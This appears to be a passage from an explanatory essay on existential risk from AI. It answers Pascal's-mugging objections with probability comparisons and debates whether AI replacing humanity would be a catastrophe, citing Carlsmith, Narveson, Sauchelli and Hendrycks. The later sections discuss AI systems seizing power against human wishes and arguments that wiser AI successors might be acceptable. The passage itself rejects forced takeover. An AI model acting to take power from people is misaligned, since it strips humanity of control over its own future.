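Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous harm. In Bostrom's illustration of the problem, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt, yet handing over the wallet still seems foolish.

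Arguments about the far future can rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. If 10^16 people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. With larger estimates of the future population, even more absurdly small probabilities would seem to matter. But if only the 8 billion or so people now alive count, the same reduction saves less than a hundredth of a life on average. The objection to relying on such tiny probabilities is therefore strong against some longtermist calculations but barely affects those of Shulman, Thornley and Jones, which don't depend on counting future people.

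The Pascal's mugging objection also stops applying once the probability is large enough for people to act on in ordinary life. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below one in 10,000, because he thought that was about a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying in the next day, and such a man doesn't worry about it. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is similar, about one in 8,500, yet most Americans wear seat belts and nobody dismisses road safety as a Pascal's mugging. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent is 500 times Buffon's limit.

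A lifetime risk of one in a thousand plainly deserves serious attention, while one in a billion is too small to justify much effort on behalf of people alive today. There is no exact cut-off between them, and the decision depends on how reliable the estimate is and how much it would cost to reduce the risk. Governments pay for asteroid searches, although the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. The sceptic in the table, whose total is about one in 2,800, might reasonably support cheap precautions and oppose expensive ones.

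A subtler version of the worry is that one person can make very little difference. Even if the risk is 5 per cent, a single researcher might lower it by only one in ten million. But a single vote in a national election can have as small a chance of changing the result, and few people conclude that elections are unimportant. Lowering the risk to 8 billion people by one in ten million would still save 800 lives on average. Someone who rejects such reasoning for individuals can still ask what governments and companies could achieve together, since their effect on the risk might be a thousand or a million times larger.

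### Whether it would be bad for AI to replace people

A few people accept that AI may replace humanity but deny that this would be a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions several grounds for this view. The philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick deny that creating additional happy people makes the world better. David Benatar's work suggests that our descendants might suffer. Our successors might also be wiser and more numerous than we are.

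Narveson's view implies that nobody loses out by never being born, but it gives no reason to ignore takeover, because people already alive can still lose their lives or freedom. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe by the value of the futures open to civilisation, so a person who holds Narveson's view can reject Carlsmith's last premise and still accept that the risk deserves serious effort.

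The claim about wiser successors is a more direct challenge. Carlsmith grants that AI systems may deserve moral concern and political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be right, but he objects to people being forced to share power. If humanity chose to hand power to AI systems after careful thought, that wouldn't be a takeover in the sense used here, because it wouldn't go against human wishes.

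Who counts as "humanity" also affects the answer. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* contrasts two theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, so no computer could be one of us, but according to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, and an artificial mind might qualify if it was enough like ours. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that people create. Sauchelli observes that a good definition has to include our distant descendants, who may belong to another species, but exclude a dangerous AI that has wiped us out.

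But even a generous definition wouldn't make a takeover harmless. If an invading army kills everyone in a town and settles there, the town still has human inhabitants, but the army has harmed the people it killed.

The dispute has become more practical as AI companies have grown more powerful. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at these companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Whether utilitarians should value such a future depends largely on whether AIs can be conscious, which has little bearing on whether they could take control. If Seth is right that only living things can be conscious, digital minds would feel no bliss.

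Even a utilitarian who rejects Seth's view has reason to fear an uncontrolled takeover. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance that digital minds can be conscious and, if they can, a 10 per cent chance that a system that seized power would fill the universe with happy ones. Her chance of getting the future she wants is then 5 per cent. People who first took a few centuries to study the question could probably do much better, and the delay would take up almost none of a future lasting billions of years.
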